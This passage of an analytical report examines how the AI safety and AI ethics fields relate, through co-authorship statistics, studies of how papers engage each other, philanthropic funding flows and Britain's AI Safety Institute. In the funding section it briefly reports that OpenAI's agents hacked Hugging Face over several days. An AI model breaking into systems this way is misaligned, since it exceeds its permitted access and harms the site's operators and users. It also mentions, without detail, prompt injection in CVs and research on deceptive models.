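Ann's paper with Xan shows why. If it was about safety, Xan has now written on safety and counts as mixed. If it was about ethics, Ann counts as mixed, and if it was about both, they both do. So a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never share a paper. Yet almost 17% of the links in the real network join a safety author to an ethics author. At least one person in each of those pairs must be a mixed author whom the calculation assigned to one side, presumably the nearer one.

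The published percentages fit this reading. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' links are to other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' links are to other ethics authors. Let *s* be the number of links inside safety, *e* the number inside ethics and *c* the number across. If those are the only kinds of link, then

*s* / (*s* + *c*) = 0.735, so *s* ≈ 2.77*c*

*e* / (*e* + *c*) = 0.682, so *e* ≈ 2.14*c*

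and the share inside a group is (2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1), which is 83.1%, exactly the reported figure. There is no room for a separate class of links to mixed authors.

The toy network shows how much this matters if we add a seventh person, Max, who has written once with Bob and once with Yas. If Max counts as a safety author, six of the nine links are inside a group and homophily is 67%, but if Max counts as a third kind of author, only five are, and homophily is 56%. Half the authors in the real network are in Max's position, so the 83.1% is better read as the share of links between people who lean the same way, many of whom have written on both subjects.

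Not all 2,328 mixed authors should be seen as bridges between the fields. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list, though many researchers use the two words for much the same thing. "Testing" and "validation" are also on the safety list, so a fairness researcher could be counted as mixed just for validating a method.

The comparison with chance is also flawed, because the labels and the links come from the same papers. Writing a safety paper together moves both co-authors towards the safety end of the scale, so co-authors would resemble each other even if everyone chose their topics at random. Shuffling the labels removes this resemblance, which makes the real network look more unusual than it is. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors by the papers they wrote with other people. Safety and ethics researchers probably do write mostly within their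 own communities, but the evidence for this is weaker than the 83.1% figure suggests.

### Brokers and distances

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the few connections between the fields are fragile. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and asked how many of these chains ran through the best-connected people. The top 5% of authors, fewer than 230 people, carried 88.1% of them. (The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the results are for authors.)

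To test whether the divide causes this concentration, the researchers kept every link in place and assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. In another test, they kept each author's number of links but changed who was linked to whom.

| Share of connecting chains that run through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
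| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

Even when the safety and ethics labels carry no information, the top 5% of authors still carry 86.4% of the chains. The divide between the two fields accounts for at most a couple of percentage points. The rest comes from the usual pattern of co-authorship, in which the chains to almost everybody pass through people such as a professor with thirty current and former students. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains through the top 1% fell to zero. It also fell to zero in both randomised networks, so the drop does not by itself show that the exchange between safety and ethics is tenuous, as they took it to.

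Safety research, taken alone, also relies on a few brokers to connect its researchers. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by doctoral students in the social sciences, maps who wrote with whom in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Fewer than a tenth of the researchers had more than one affiliation across the papers, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter when ranked by how many chains of co-authors ran through them. The students picked the papers by hand, and commenters said 200 was too few. Still, the reliance on a few brokers is hard to call a symptom of the safety–ethics divide, since it also occurs inside safety.

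In one of the removal tests, as Roytburg and Miller took out more of the best-connected authors, homophily rose from 83.1% to 85.8% after 100 removals and 90.7% after 400. Prominent researchers therefore seem to cross between the fields more than others do.

The remaining measure is distance. A chain of no more than five links connects 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. This difference looks like clear evidence of a barrier. An appendix to the 2025 version, omitted from the published proceedings, gives a fuller picture.

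| Pairs connected within | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics author is more likely to be connected to a safety author than to another ethics author. The connection rate for pairs within a field averages 19.3%, which is also below the 21.5% expected by chance. That benchmark may be too high, perhaps because shuffling gives safety and ethics labels to mixed authors, who tend to be better connected. At seven steps, the connection rates within and across the fields are too close to distinguish the difference from chance.

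Co-authorship looks more like a dense safety network beside a looser ethics one than two isolated camps. Ethics draws on law, philosophy and sociology as well as computer science, so a lawyer who writes about liability may share no more co-authors with an engineer who measures bias than with a safety researcher.

Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship shows social and institutional separation but can miss other kinds of influence. Safety researchers may read FAccT papers closely without ever co-writing a paper with anyone from FAccT. The conference record also leaves out the safety field's many preprints.

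### Four ways to treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closer to measuring that kind of influence, since they looked at what authors write about the other field. The current version of their study, from October 2026, covers 3,555 papers, about half from ethics and half from safety. They scored each paper on how much it engages with the other field and how well it integrates the two fields' concerns, counting 3 and 4 as high. They then used the two scores to sort the papers into four modes.

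| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What the authors do | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Reject or try to discredit the other field's framing | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Leave the other field's positions alone | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Set both fields' concerns side by side without discussing where they conflict | 1.36% | 2.71% |
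| Critical bridging | High | High | Map the disagreements and look for work to do jointly | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Disengagement covers the 95.4% of papers that scored low on both scales, so the other three modes are rare. Prunkl and Whittlestone's criticism of the labels "near-term" and "long-term" counts as bridging because they addressed the dispute directly and proposed a way to reduce it. Huang and colleagues' paper on a public deliberation to decide how a language model should behave is an example of coexistence. They used an idea from ethics as an alignment method but said little about the safety field's main worries. Confrontational authors on the ethics side argue, for instance, that fears of losing control assume AI systems work far better than they do. On the safety side, one paper rejects the whole project of building machines that are moral agents.

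Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, while safety papers are about twice as likely to coexist with the other field or to bridge the two. All three differences are statistically significant. About 40% of safety papers mention ethics at least once, while 25% of ethics papers mention safety, though most of these mentions are only passing citations.

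This fits Häggström's impression that calls for the other side to be quiet come mainly from ethicists. But the comparison is based on 26 confrontational ethics papers and 6 confrontational safety papers, and the choice of sources may explain part of the difference. FAccT and AIES publish critical essays, while the safety collection consists largely of papers by labs and individual researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out blog posts, where safety researchers would probably publish any rude criticism of ethics.

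The scores also need careful interpretation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose a four-point scale so that the model couldn't give uncertain cases a middle score. But their own agreement with the model became respectable only after they had revised some of their scores in light of its reasons, so the final figures don't compare independent judgments. They scored all 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 chosen at random from the disengaged papers, 272 in total.

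This kind of check is also much better at catching papers the model wrongly called unusual than at finding unusual papers it missed. It covered only 100 of the more than 3,300 papers labelled disengaged. If 1% of all the papers with that label were really bridging papers, there would be about 34 to add to the 59 already counted, and a random sample of 100 would miss all of them more than a third of the time. The number of bridging papers could easily be wrong by that much, although disengagement would still be by far the most common mode.

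### Shared problems, different questions

Authors who don't engage with the other field often work on the same problems as people in it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the risks and remedies in each collection of papers and found a good deal of overlap, though researchers in the two fields tend to ask different questions about the same topic.

| Shared problem | Usual question in ethics | Usual question in safety |
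|---|---|---|
| Opaque models | Can the people affected understand and contest a decision? | Can developers monitor and control what happens inside the model? |
| Poor benchmarks | Do the tests measure fairness properly? | Do they measure robustness, misuse and dangerous capabilities? |
| Weak governance | Who is liable? | Is the system reliable throughout its life? |
| Undisclosed training data | Where did the data come from, and did anyone consent? | What has the model memorised, and how does it generalise? |
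| Conditions that change after training | Does the system stay fair? | Does it keep working? |
| Human values | Whose values should the system follow? | How can a system learn values from behaviour or feedback? |

Other problems belong almost entirely to one field. Only the ethics authors write much about facial recognition, algorithmic management of workers, the environmental costs of AI, or the lack of ways to challenge automated decisions. Safety authors also rarely work with the communities a system affects. Only the safety authors write much about agents that collude, self-improving systems, outsiders who tamper with an agent's rewards, and models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reach their answers. They also do most of the research on the internal circuits of neural networks.

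The fields engage with each other most directly over values. About 31% of bridging papers deal with moral reasoning and about 25% with reward modelling, which trains a system on a learned measure of what people want. Both subjects are just as common in confrontational papers, but each appears in only about a tenth of disengaged papers. A bridging author might use reward modelling to give a system the values of a particular community, while a confrontational author might object that no single reward can represent people who disagree. A shared problem is therefore a poor predictor of whether two fields will cooperate.

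Nearly half of the bridging papers treat discrimination and related harms as a risk, compared with 35% of disengaged papers. Yet authors who engage with the other field are less likely than disengaged authors to work on methods for making systems fairer, and seem to leave that work to specialists. These differences are too small to be statistically reliable, though they point the same way in all three modes of engagement.

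Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the validity of tests offers the best opening for joint work. Three-quarters of the papers in the three rare modes, in both fields, discuss what evidence a claim about safety needs. Ethics authors complain that many benchmarks don't define what they measure. Safety authors worry that a probe meant to detect whether a model regards a sentence as true may only detect whether the sentence contains a "not". Both groups doubt that tests measure what they are supposed to, so a joint standard for evidence would be useful to both. A language model coded the papers for this analysis, and nobody checked its coding against independent human judgment.

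### Where the security researchers went

None of these studies treats security as a separate community. Roytburg and Miller put "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" on the safety list, and told their model to reject papers about protecting systems from traditional cybersecurity threats. They therefore count someone who hides instructions in a CV to fool a hiring chatbot as a safety researcher, but leave out someone who stops intruders from stealing the applicants' files. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh include papers from Britain's AI Security Institute in their safety collection. Neither study covers the general security conferences, such as USENIX Security.

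Researchers were poisoning training data by 2012, four years before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Qi and colleagues describe safety and security research as having developed in different communities around different problems. This history doesn't support Roytburg and Miller's description of AI security as a field that adapts the concerns of AI safety to present-day systems. Studies that treat security as part of safety don't show whether security researchers write with safety researchers, with ethicists or mainly with each other.

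None of the 59 bridging papers, which engage with the other field, works on robustness and resilience to attack, compared with 20.19% of the disengaged papers. However, that category also includes work on inputs unlike the training data and on cautious reinforcement learning, neither of which requires an attacker. 15% of the bridging papers do discuss the malicious exploitation of AI systems, but mainly as a question of policy, such as who should have access to a model's weights. They lack engineering work on it, as they do on most technical subjects.

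### Sharing a conference without sharing a paper

*Whose Safety?*, a 2026 study by Silva and Serena Oduro, covers 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. A language model classified the papers based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they overtook ethics papers. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period but stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of each year's papers.

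Safety papers have therefore not displaced ethics papers at the conferences overall. The share of ethics papers did fall at the mainstream machine-learning and language-processing conferences, to 4.2% by 2025, but about two-thirds of ethics papers still appeared there rather than at the specialist ethics venues. The mainstream conferences published 97.1% of safety papers, while the ethics venues published only 63 papers on safety. Researchers from the two fields can easily meet at NeurIPS, but safety researchers have little professional reason to go to FAccT.

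Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, focusing on highly capable systems, while Roytburg and Miller also included robustness and explainability, so the two counts are not comparable. Even the narrow definition includes security work, since a quarter of the safety papers are about red-teaming (trying to make a system fail) or adversarial robustness. Few of the safety papers at these conferences address the catastrophes that ethicists and safety campaigners argue about in public. Only 28 of the 2,182 (1.3%) are mainly about deception, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risks.

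Silva and Oduro's main concern is race. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as the model for all humanity. They argue that AI safety researchers likewise decide whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose as mere bias. In their collection, eight safety papers mention race and none mentions Black communities. They acknowledge that this is partly because their definitions place most work on social bias under ethics, and they add a test that doesn't depend on those definitions. Across both fields, only three of the 254 papers that focus on race describe racial harm in the language of safety.

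Another explanation for the finding is that safety papers rarely mention harm to anyone in their abstracts. Only 11.3% mention harm to any people or social group there, compared with 77.8% of ethics papers. About 94% of the safety papers use automated measurements, and about 1% collect data from human participants. Researchers who study the circuits inside a language model usually name no community. Silva and Oduro think the field should study people more, and whether it should is a fair question, but a lack of people in the abstracts isn't in itself evidence of indifference to Black people in particular.

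### When silence is ordinary

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but they give the lowest mark for engagement to any paper that never addresses the other field, whether or not the omission is deliberate. The most common reason for the omission is probably that the researchers had no need to address the other field. A statistician who tests whether a ranking of job applicants is fair, for example, doesn't need a view on the loss of human control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves describe the typical disengaged paper as a narrow technical or empirical contribution.

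Neither study compares safety and ethics with fields that have no history of conflict. If someone scored papers on computer vision and speech recognition in the same way, the great majority would very likely count as disengaged too. Their co-authorship network might also show a homophily of 80% or more. Without that comparison, neither 83.1% nor 95.4% shows that safety and ethics are unusually far apart.

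Of the 93 researchers Bo and colleagues surveyed, 77 identified with more than one research area. Their interviewees described the obstacle between safety and ethics more as a lack of contacts and knowledge than as a disagreement about what matters. Methods and money also keep researchers apart. One technical researcher had to drop a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI when a grant fell through, while another interviewee put the cost of a purely computational paper at under $1,000. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference for both communities, so their participants were probably more open to the other field than most researchers are.

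Some of the separation comes from pressure by supervisors and colleagues. One doctoral student told Bo and colleagues about working social questions into a thesis while making it look like ordinary AI research, because the supervisor cared only about benchmarks. Another feared that if she studied people, her theoretically minded colleagues would decide she was there only because she was a woman. In a co-authorship network, both students would look the same as someone who prefers mathematics.

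Specialisation is a drawback when one field's safeguard causes a problem in an area that another field works on. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a proof that it is harder to train a model to be both robust and private than to achieve either alone, so a team that works on robustness without thinking about privacy may rule out a protection that another team has promised. Silva and Oduro found half a dozen papers showing that toxicity filters, hate-speech classifiers or alignment training can harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. All of these papers present their results as ethics, so a safety researcher who reads only safety papers could keep using such a filter without learning that it harms these users.

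## Philanthropic money for safety, ethics and security

The fields are most likely to compete directly for money, because a dollar given to one can't go to another. Even fields that ignore each other's papers can apply to the same foundations. Most of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from a few donors with technology fortunes. Much of the money for AI ethics comes from American foundations that also fund work on inequality, education and the arts.

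### Two pools

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

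Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory of funders, describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient itself links the money to AI and counts more than $150 million for biosecurity separately.

The other pool is Humanity AI, which ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Packard, launched in October 2025 with a pledge of $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation lists the initiative's priorities as democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Its examples of security are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit, so the term has little to do with hacking here.

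Humanity AI announced its first pooled grants in May 2026. Two of its founders, the Mellon and Ford foundations, both reported a total of more than $18 million, with $8 million for the first grantees and $10 million for an open call later in the year. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists nine organisations that received $500,000 each, while Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten. Both also include $3 million for AI Civics, a project to bring people together in libraries to discuss how communities can direct the use of AI. With AI Civics, nine grants add up to $7.5 million and ten to $8 million, so Ford's list must be the complete one. Ford also reports twelve grantees, which fits if it counts the two partners in AI Civics, Data & Society and the Digital Public Library of America, separately.

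Six of the ten work on accountability, rights or the conduct of the technology industry: the AI Now Institute, the DAIR Institute, TechEquity, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Partnership on AI, and the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice (the one missing from Mellon's list). The Council on Foreign Relations will spend its grant on policy analysis, the Pulitzer Center on journalism, Kinfolk Tech on art and collective memory, and Student Defense on guidance for colleges. So about a quarter of the first $8 million went to organisations that few people at FAccT would consider part of their field.

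### $100 million a year against $351 million

If the ten foundations spread their pledge evenly, they will spend $100 million a year. Coefficient committed three and a half times that in 2025 and plans to commit at least ten times that in 2026.

These ratios are rough, mainly because they compare a pledge with commitments. Humanity AI could attract more partners or fall short of its $500 million pledge. The ten foundations will also give much of that money through separate grants in line with the shared priorities, and they might have made some of those grants anyway. Coefficient's figure covers grants it has approved, but it includes money for later years. It recently approved $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. Its grantees' spending will therefore rise more slowly than its commitments.

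The funding categories are also loosely defined on both sides. Humanity AI includes arts and education. On the safety side, Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is $409 million rather than $351 million because it combines two of Coefficient's funds, one of which is for global catastrophic risks generally.

Neither pool includes all of its community's funding. The thirteen funders in Manifund's table gave about $566 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Those sums include some money twice, because Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, and Moskovitz also puts money into two of the other funds on the list. Humanity AI leaves out whatever universities, governments and other foundations spend on ethics research.

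Counting every AI-related grant to charities would also overstate funding for ethics. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave $50 million to 163 American charities in October 2026, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). That is more than six times what Humanity AI's pooled fund had given its first grantees. But the charities provide local services, art and journalism, and the money is for exploring how AI could help them. Some may end up asking ethical questions, such as who is accountable for a benefits chatbot, but that isn't the fund's main purpose.

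Each of these corrections is much smaller than the gap. Philanthropists give several times as much to AI safety as Humanity AI plans to give to everything on its list, and the difference grew in 2026.

### Separate donors

A large gap in funding isn't evidence of competition. The AI Now Institute's $500,000 came from foundations that are not among the main funders of alignment research, and Resolution's $160 million came from an organisation that has never been a major funder of AI ethics. Neither grant is likely to have reduced the other community's funding.

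Coefficient Giving also says that its main constraint is staff time. A funder with more money than it has time to give away doesn't have to deny an ethicist a grant in order to fund a safety researcher. Coefficient Giving still turns down good proposals, which could come from ethics groups but also from many safety groups.

It is harder to say whether the ten foundations would have given as much without the boom in safety funding. They might have given less, because the boom helped make AI a subject that every foundation felt it needed a position on. But ChatGPT and their own grantees might already have persuaded them to give the same amount. When MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, justified the initiative, he objected to a handful of companies making all the decisions about AI and did not mention safety donors.

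### Where the money crosses over

Direct competition is most likely where one donor pays for both communities. The best example is the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, for Moskovitz. Most of its grants aim to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. In 2024 it added a Fairness Track and a Freedom Track. SFF's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) defends fairness and freedom as valuable in themselves and as "an indispensable stepping-stone to mitigating future risks to humanity". The Fairness Track's guiding question for 2026 was how to use AI "to empower the disempowered".

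The fund decides on grants by simulation. Each evaluator, or "recommender", estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each applicant, and the estimate usually falls as an applicant gets more. The donors make similar estimates of how much they want to defer to each recommender. Software then calculates the grants that these estimates imply, and in 2025 Tallinn could adjust the results before making them. A separate "mean" recommender averages all the estimates. The results by track were as follows.

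| Recommenders | Planned for 2025 | Recommended in 2025 | Planned for 2026 | Recommended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $6–12M | $14.97M | $10–20M | $13.49M |
| Freedom Track | $2–4M | $13.99M | $2–4M | $31.22M |
| Fairness Track | $2–4M | $1.80M | $2–4M | $8.02M |
| Mean of all recommenders | none | $3.58M | none | $10.40M |
| Total | $10–20M | $34.33M | $14–28M | $63.13M |

The Fairness Track's share rose from 5% to 13%, while the Main Track recommended slightly less than the year before. The whole round nearly doubled when Moskovitz joined, and the Freedom Track took most of the increase, so these changes may not mean that ethics gained at the expense of safety. More importantly, Fairness Track money does not necessarily go to AI ethics.

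Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists every grant by track. Irene Solaiman, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár were among the named recommenders on the Fairness Track. Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár's study of the two literatures had found little bridging between them. The track's largest recommendation was $318,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which has long worked on advanced AI. It also recommended $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation, and $170,000 each for FAR.AI and Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell. Wang's lab received nothing from any other track. FAR.AI, a safety research group, received commitments of more than $30 million that year from Coefficient and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

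The totals differ when grants are sorted by the labels applicants chose for themselves. In 2025, applications that targeted fairness alone received $3.6 million, and those that targeted both fairness and freedom received another $10.71 million. The fund therefore gave $1.8 million, $3.6 million or $14.3 million for fairness that year, depending on the definition. SFF warns that recommenders crossed between tracks so often in 2025 that the divisions meant less.

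For 2026, the fund's running list of grants gives donors and amounts but not tracks, so the destination of the $8.02 million has to come from a process of elimination. The recipients that look closest to AI ethics are:

- EvalEval, a project on the evaluation of AI systems ($560,000)
- the LIL Lab at Cornell ($460,000)
- the AI & Democracy Foundation ($354,000)
- the Civic Machines Lab at the Technical University of Munich ($170,000)
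- the European Center for Not-For-Profit Law ($142,000).

Together they received about $1.7 million. Even if the Fairness Track had recommended all of it, that would be about a fifth of the track's total. Adding groups that work on whistleblowing, healthcare and African participation in AI governance brings the sum to about $3.4 million. At least half of the track's money therefore probably went to organisations that most people would place in AI safety or outside both fields. The track broadened what a safety donor funds, but it directed much less money to the ethics community than its name suggests.

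The Packard Foundation, a founder of Humanity AI, has moved in the opposite direction by funding safety work. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists from different countries discuss how to reduce AI risks. The second grant came from the foundation's programme on "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", so it would look like ethics funding to anyone sorting Packard's grants by programme. Packard also helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, which totals just over $10 million. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund's other backers included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Tallinn.

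Other funding is harder to assign to one community. The Future of Life Institute gave $1.95 million in 2025 to IASEAI, the association for both communities, which was more than the Fairness Track recommended that year for all its applicants combined. Coefficient has its own programme on AI and global health. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call from Coefficient worth $10–30 million for research and policy on how AI will affect people's health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries. The call excludes proposals that simply build a new health tool. Coefficient classifies this work as global health, although who benefits from a technology and who bears its risks are also ordinary questions in AI ethics.

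Apart from that call, the grants from one community's donors to the other are tiny compared with Coefficient's $1 billion. They show that some donors consider the two agendas compatible, but they are too small to show that either community depends on the other's donors.

### Money for security

Funding for AI security is harder to trace because much of it isn't philanthropic. Companies worried about prompt injection can buy products to stop it, so investors can hope to profit by funding the businesses that make them. There are far fewer customers for research on whether a future system might deceive its developers or whether a rejected job applicant can contest a ranking.

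Some safety funders have begun to act like investors. According to Manifund, Halcyon Futures starts organisations in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity. It offers non-profits up to $3 million and companies up to $5 million in venture capital, sometimes much more. Halcyon says the 30 organisations it has launched went on to raise $500 million. Coefficient also expects to make several investments in AI and biosecurity companies over the next few years.

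Government programmes often mix the two fields. AI Forge, run by the American military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers universities about $1.5 million a year per project for research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. A safety researcher could work on any of these topics without considering hackers. In Britain, Nvidia has promised computing power that it values at $250 million over five years for research on the "safety and security" of AI agents, and the government's Alignment Project pools more than £27 million from public and private backers.

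The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme funds parts of security, safety and ethics from one budget. It covers biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, and Manifund expects it to give $250 million this year. By November the foundation had not published a list of recipients, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money is going to cyber defence.

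In its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient Giving says it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". It dates this work to 2015, when research on attacks against AI models was already under way. The claim is more plausible for the parts of AI security that safety researchers asked for, such as preventing states from stealing frontier model weights. Coefficient's $351 million figure combines safety, security and field-building, so it doesn't show whether security funding has grown at the expense of safety funding.

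The grants from SFF show more clearly what a safety donor wants from security. In 2026, TamperSec received $598,000 for hardware that helps verify how people use AI and protects model weights. Trustless TEE, Security Level 5 and Ulyssean, which also work on secure computing, received $1.95 million between them. Together the four received about $2.5 million, more than the combined total for the five recipients closest to ethics. Tallinn wants hardware-level controls on AI so that he can restrict dangerous systems, and safety and security complement each other here because the controls would be useless if anyone could tamper with them.

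In July 2026 the dependence went the other way, and a security investigation relied on safety researchers. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, over several days. Smith (2026) recounts in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Hugging Face needed to know how the intruders got in, which is a security question, but the intruders were AI systems, and explaining their behaviour took people who study how models go wrong. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November for its research, so donors to safety research had, in effect, also paid for part of a security investigation.

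### Do donors decide which risks count?

Critics of the safety community often say that its priorities are those of its donors, and the claim has some obvious support. When Coefficient began funding the field in 2015, the field was very small, and the organisation spent much of its money on early research centres and on training people to work in them. It usually finds grantees through its own research rather than waiting for applications. Project Tailwind, its 2026 programme for people who want to start safety organisations, automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A computer scientist who wants to study how language models treat minority dialects would have to connect the work to catastrophic risk or not apply. If enough people adapt their proposals in this way, a priority set by donors will look like one that researchers reached on their own.

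A donor can change a field without anyone lying or changing their mind, just by paying some of the people already in it to stay while others leave for better-paid work. The ten foundations behind Humanity AI could change AI ethics in the same way, where a sociologist may find it easier to win a grant for a project on democracy than for one on a narrow flaw in a benchmark.

How far this has happened is much less clear. In Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers, safety research grew fast, as donors would want, but hardly any of it dealt with catastrophic risks. If donors were trying to increase that share, they had little success by 2025. The count excludes preprints and the staff of policy organisations, where donors may have had more influence.

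Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, answered a version of the charge in his interview with Smith. He thinks philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but neither majority support among voters nor paying customers. Safety research was such a cause ten years ago, when most people found it weird, and he says groups like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy. When Smith asked why Coefficient doesn't do more for American democracy, Berger said it does spend on that, but the subject is less neglected than others.

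Neglect was a good argument for funding AI safety in 2015, but it is weaker in 2026. AI safety's main funders expect to give $1.85 billion in a year, so the field has a worse claim to being neglected than it used to. AI ethics, which gets perhaps a tenth of that from Humanity AI's founders and others, has a better one. Berger could reply that funding should be judged relative to the size of the problem, and that even $1.85 billion is small if there is a serious chance of everyone dying. He could add that courts, regulators and universities already do a lot about discrimination. Both replies are reasonable, but the first depends on the probability of catastrophe, which the two communities dispute.

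Another criticism is that the donors' fortunes depend on the companies their grantees are supposed to watch. The OpenAI Foundation owns part of OpenAI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth tied up in AI. He asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Funders have taken some precautions. By default, Coefficient gives any shares it acquires in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies its grantees recommend. This doesn't affect the wealth a donor already holds, however. The Astralis Foundation, which expects to mobilise about $100 million in 2026, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

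The record does not support the simplest version of this charge well, which is that AI money buys a harmless kind of safety research. Tallinn wants speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. In the 2026 round, he and Moskovitz gave about $1.5 million to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful systems and is an unlikely choice for donors trying to protect an investment in AI. The charge also does not separate safety from ethics neatly, because technology money funds ethics too. Omidyar and Packard, two of Humanity AI's founders, owe their money to eBay and Hewlett-Packard.

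SFF takes a more interesting approach by letting people with different values recommend grants. This gave two scholars who study the divide between the fields some control over a safety donor's money. But the donor, Tallinn, still chose how far to defer to each of them, and the amounts in 2025 were small.

The imbalance may soon grow. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that donors who spent a tenth of this each year would give away around $40 billion, less than a tenth of all American philanthropy. Just 1% of the $40 billion would give AI safety $400 million a year, four times Humanity AI's average. Anthropic has since gone public, and many of the people who will decide where this money goes work there.

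### Competition for staff

Funding can grow much faster than the number of people who know how to test a large language model. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising safety projects than people to work on them, and encourages its strongest grantees to raise salaries "to compete for top talent". Funders are short of staff too. The OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient to lead its work on disease, and in July 2026 Michael Belinsky left Schmidt Sciences, where he ran the AI safety programme, to join the same foundation. As of November, Manifund could find no one named to replace him at Schmidt. Berger says government AI safety institutes have also struggled to keep their staff.

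Ethics groups probably feel this most when they try to hire engineers. The non-profit company that runs SFF's grant rounds has advertised engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000 a year. Even at the low end of that range, one engineer's salary would use up one of Humanity AI's $500,000 grants in two years. BlueDot offers up to $200,000 to a person who wants to move into AI safety or biosecurity full-time. An engineer who could either audit hiring chatbots for bias or test frontier models for deception is likely to earn more testing the models.

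A lawyer who works on discrimination or a sociologist who interviews gig workers has less to gain from moving to a safety organisation, because fewer of them need those skills. Manifund and Berger describe people moving between funders or out of government, but none moving from an ethics group to a safety group. A fair test would follow people with the skills for both kinds of work and record which jobs they turned down and why. Because safety and ethics groups have separate donors, a safety grant is unlikely to reduce an ethics group's funding, but it could still allow a safety group to hire an engineer the ethics group was about to hire.

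## The renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute

Safety and ethics groups can usually apply to different donors, but a government institute has one remit and one budget, so ministers must decide which risks it studies. British ministers founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study everything from bias to the loss of human control. In February 2025 their successors renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. They also said its work would not change, which critics doubted.

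### Two remits

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small government team that tested advanced models. In the launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes planned evaluations in four areas. One was "societal impacts", including biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The department put both safety and security in scope. It also expected to build on the work of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect people and later became one of the main critics of the renaming.

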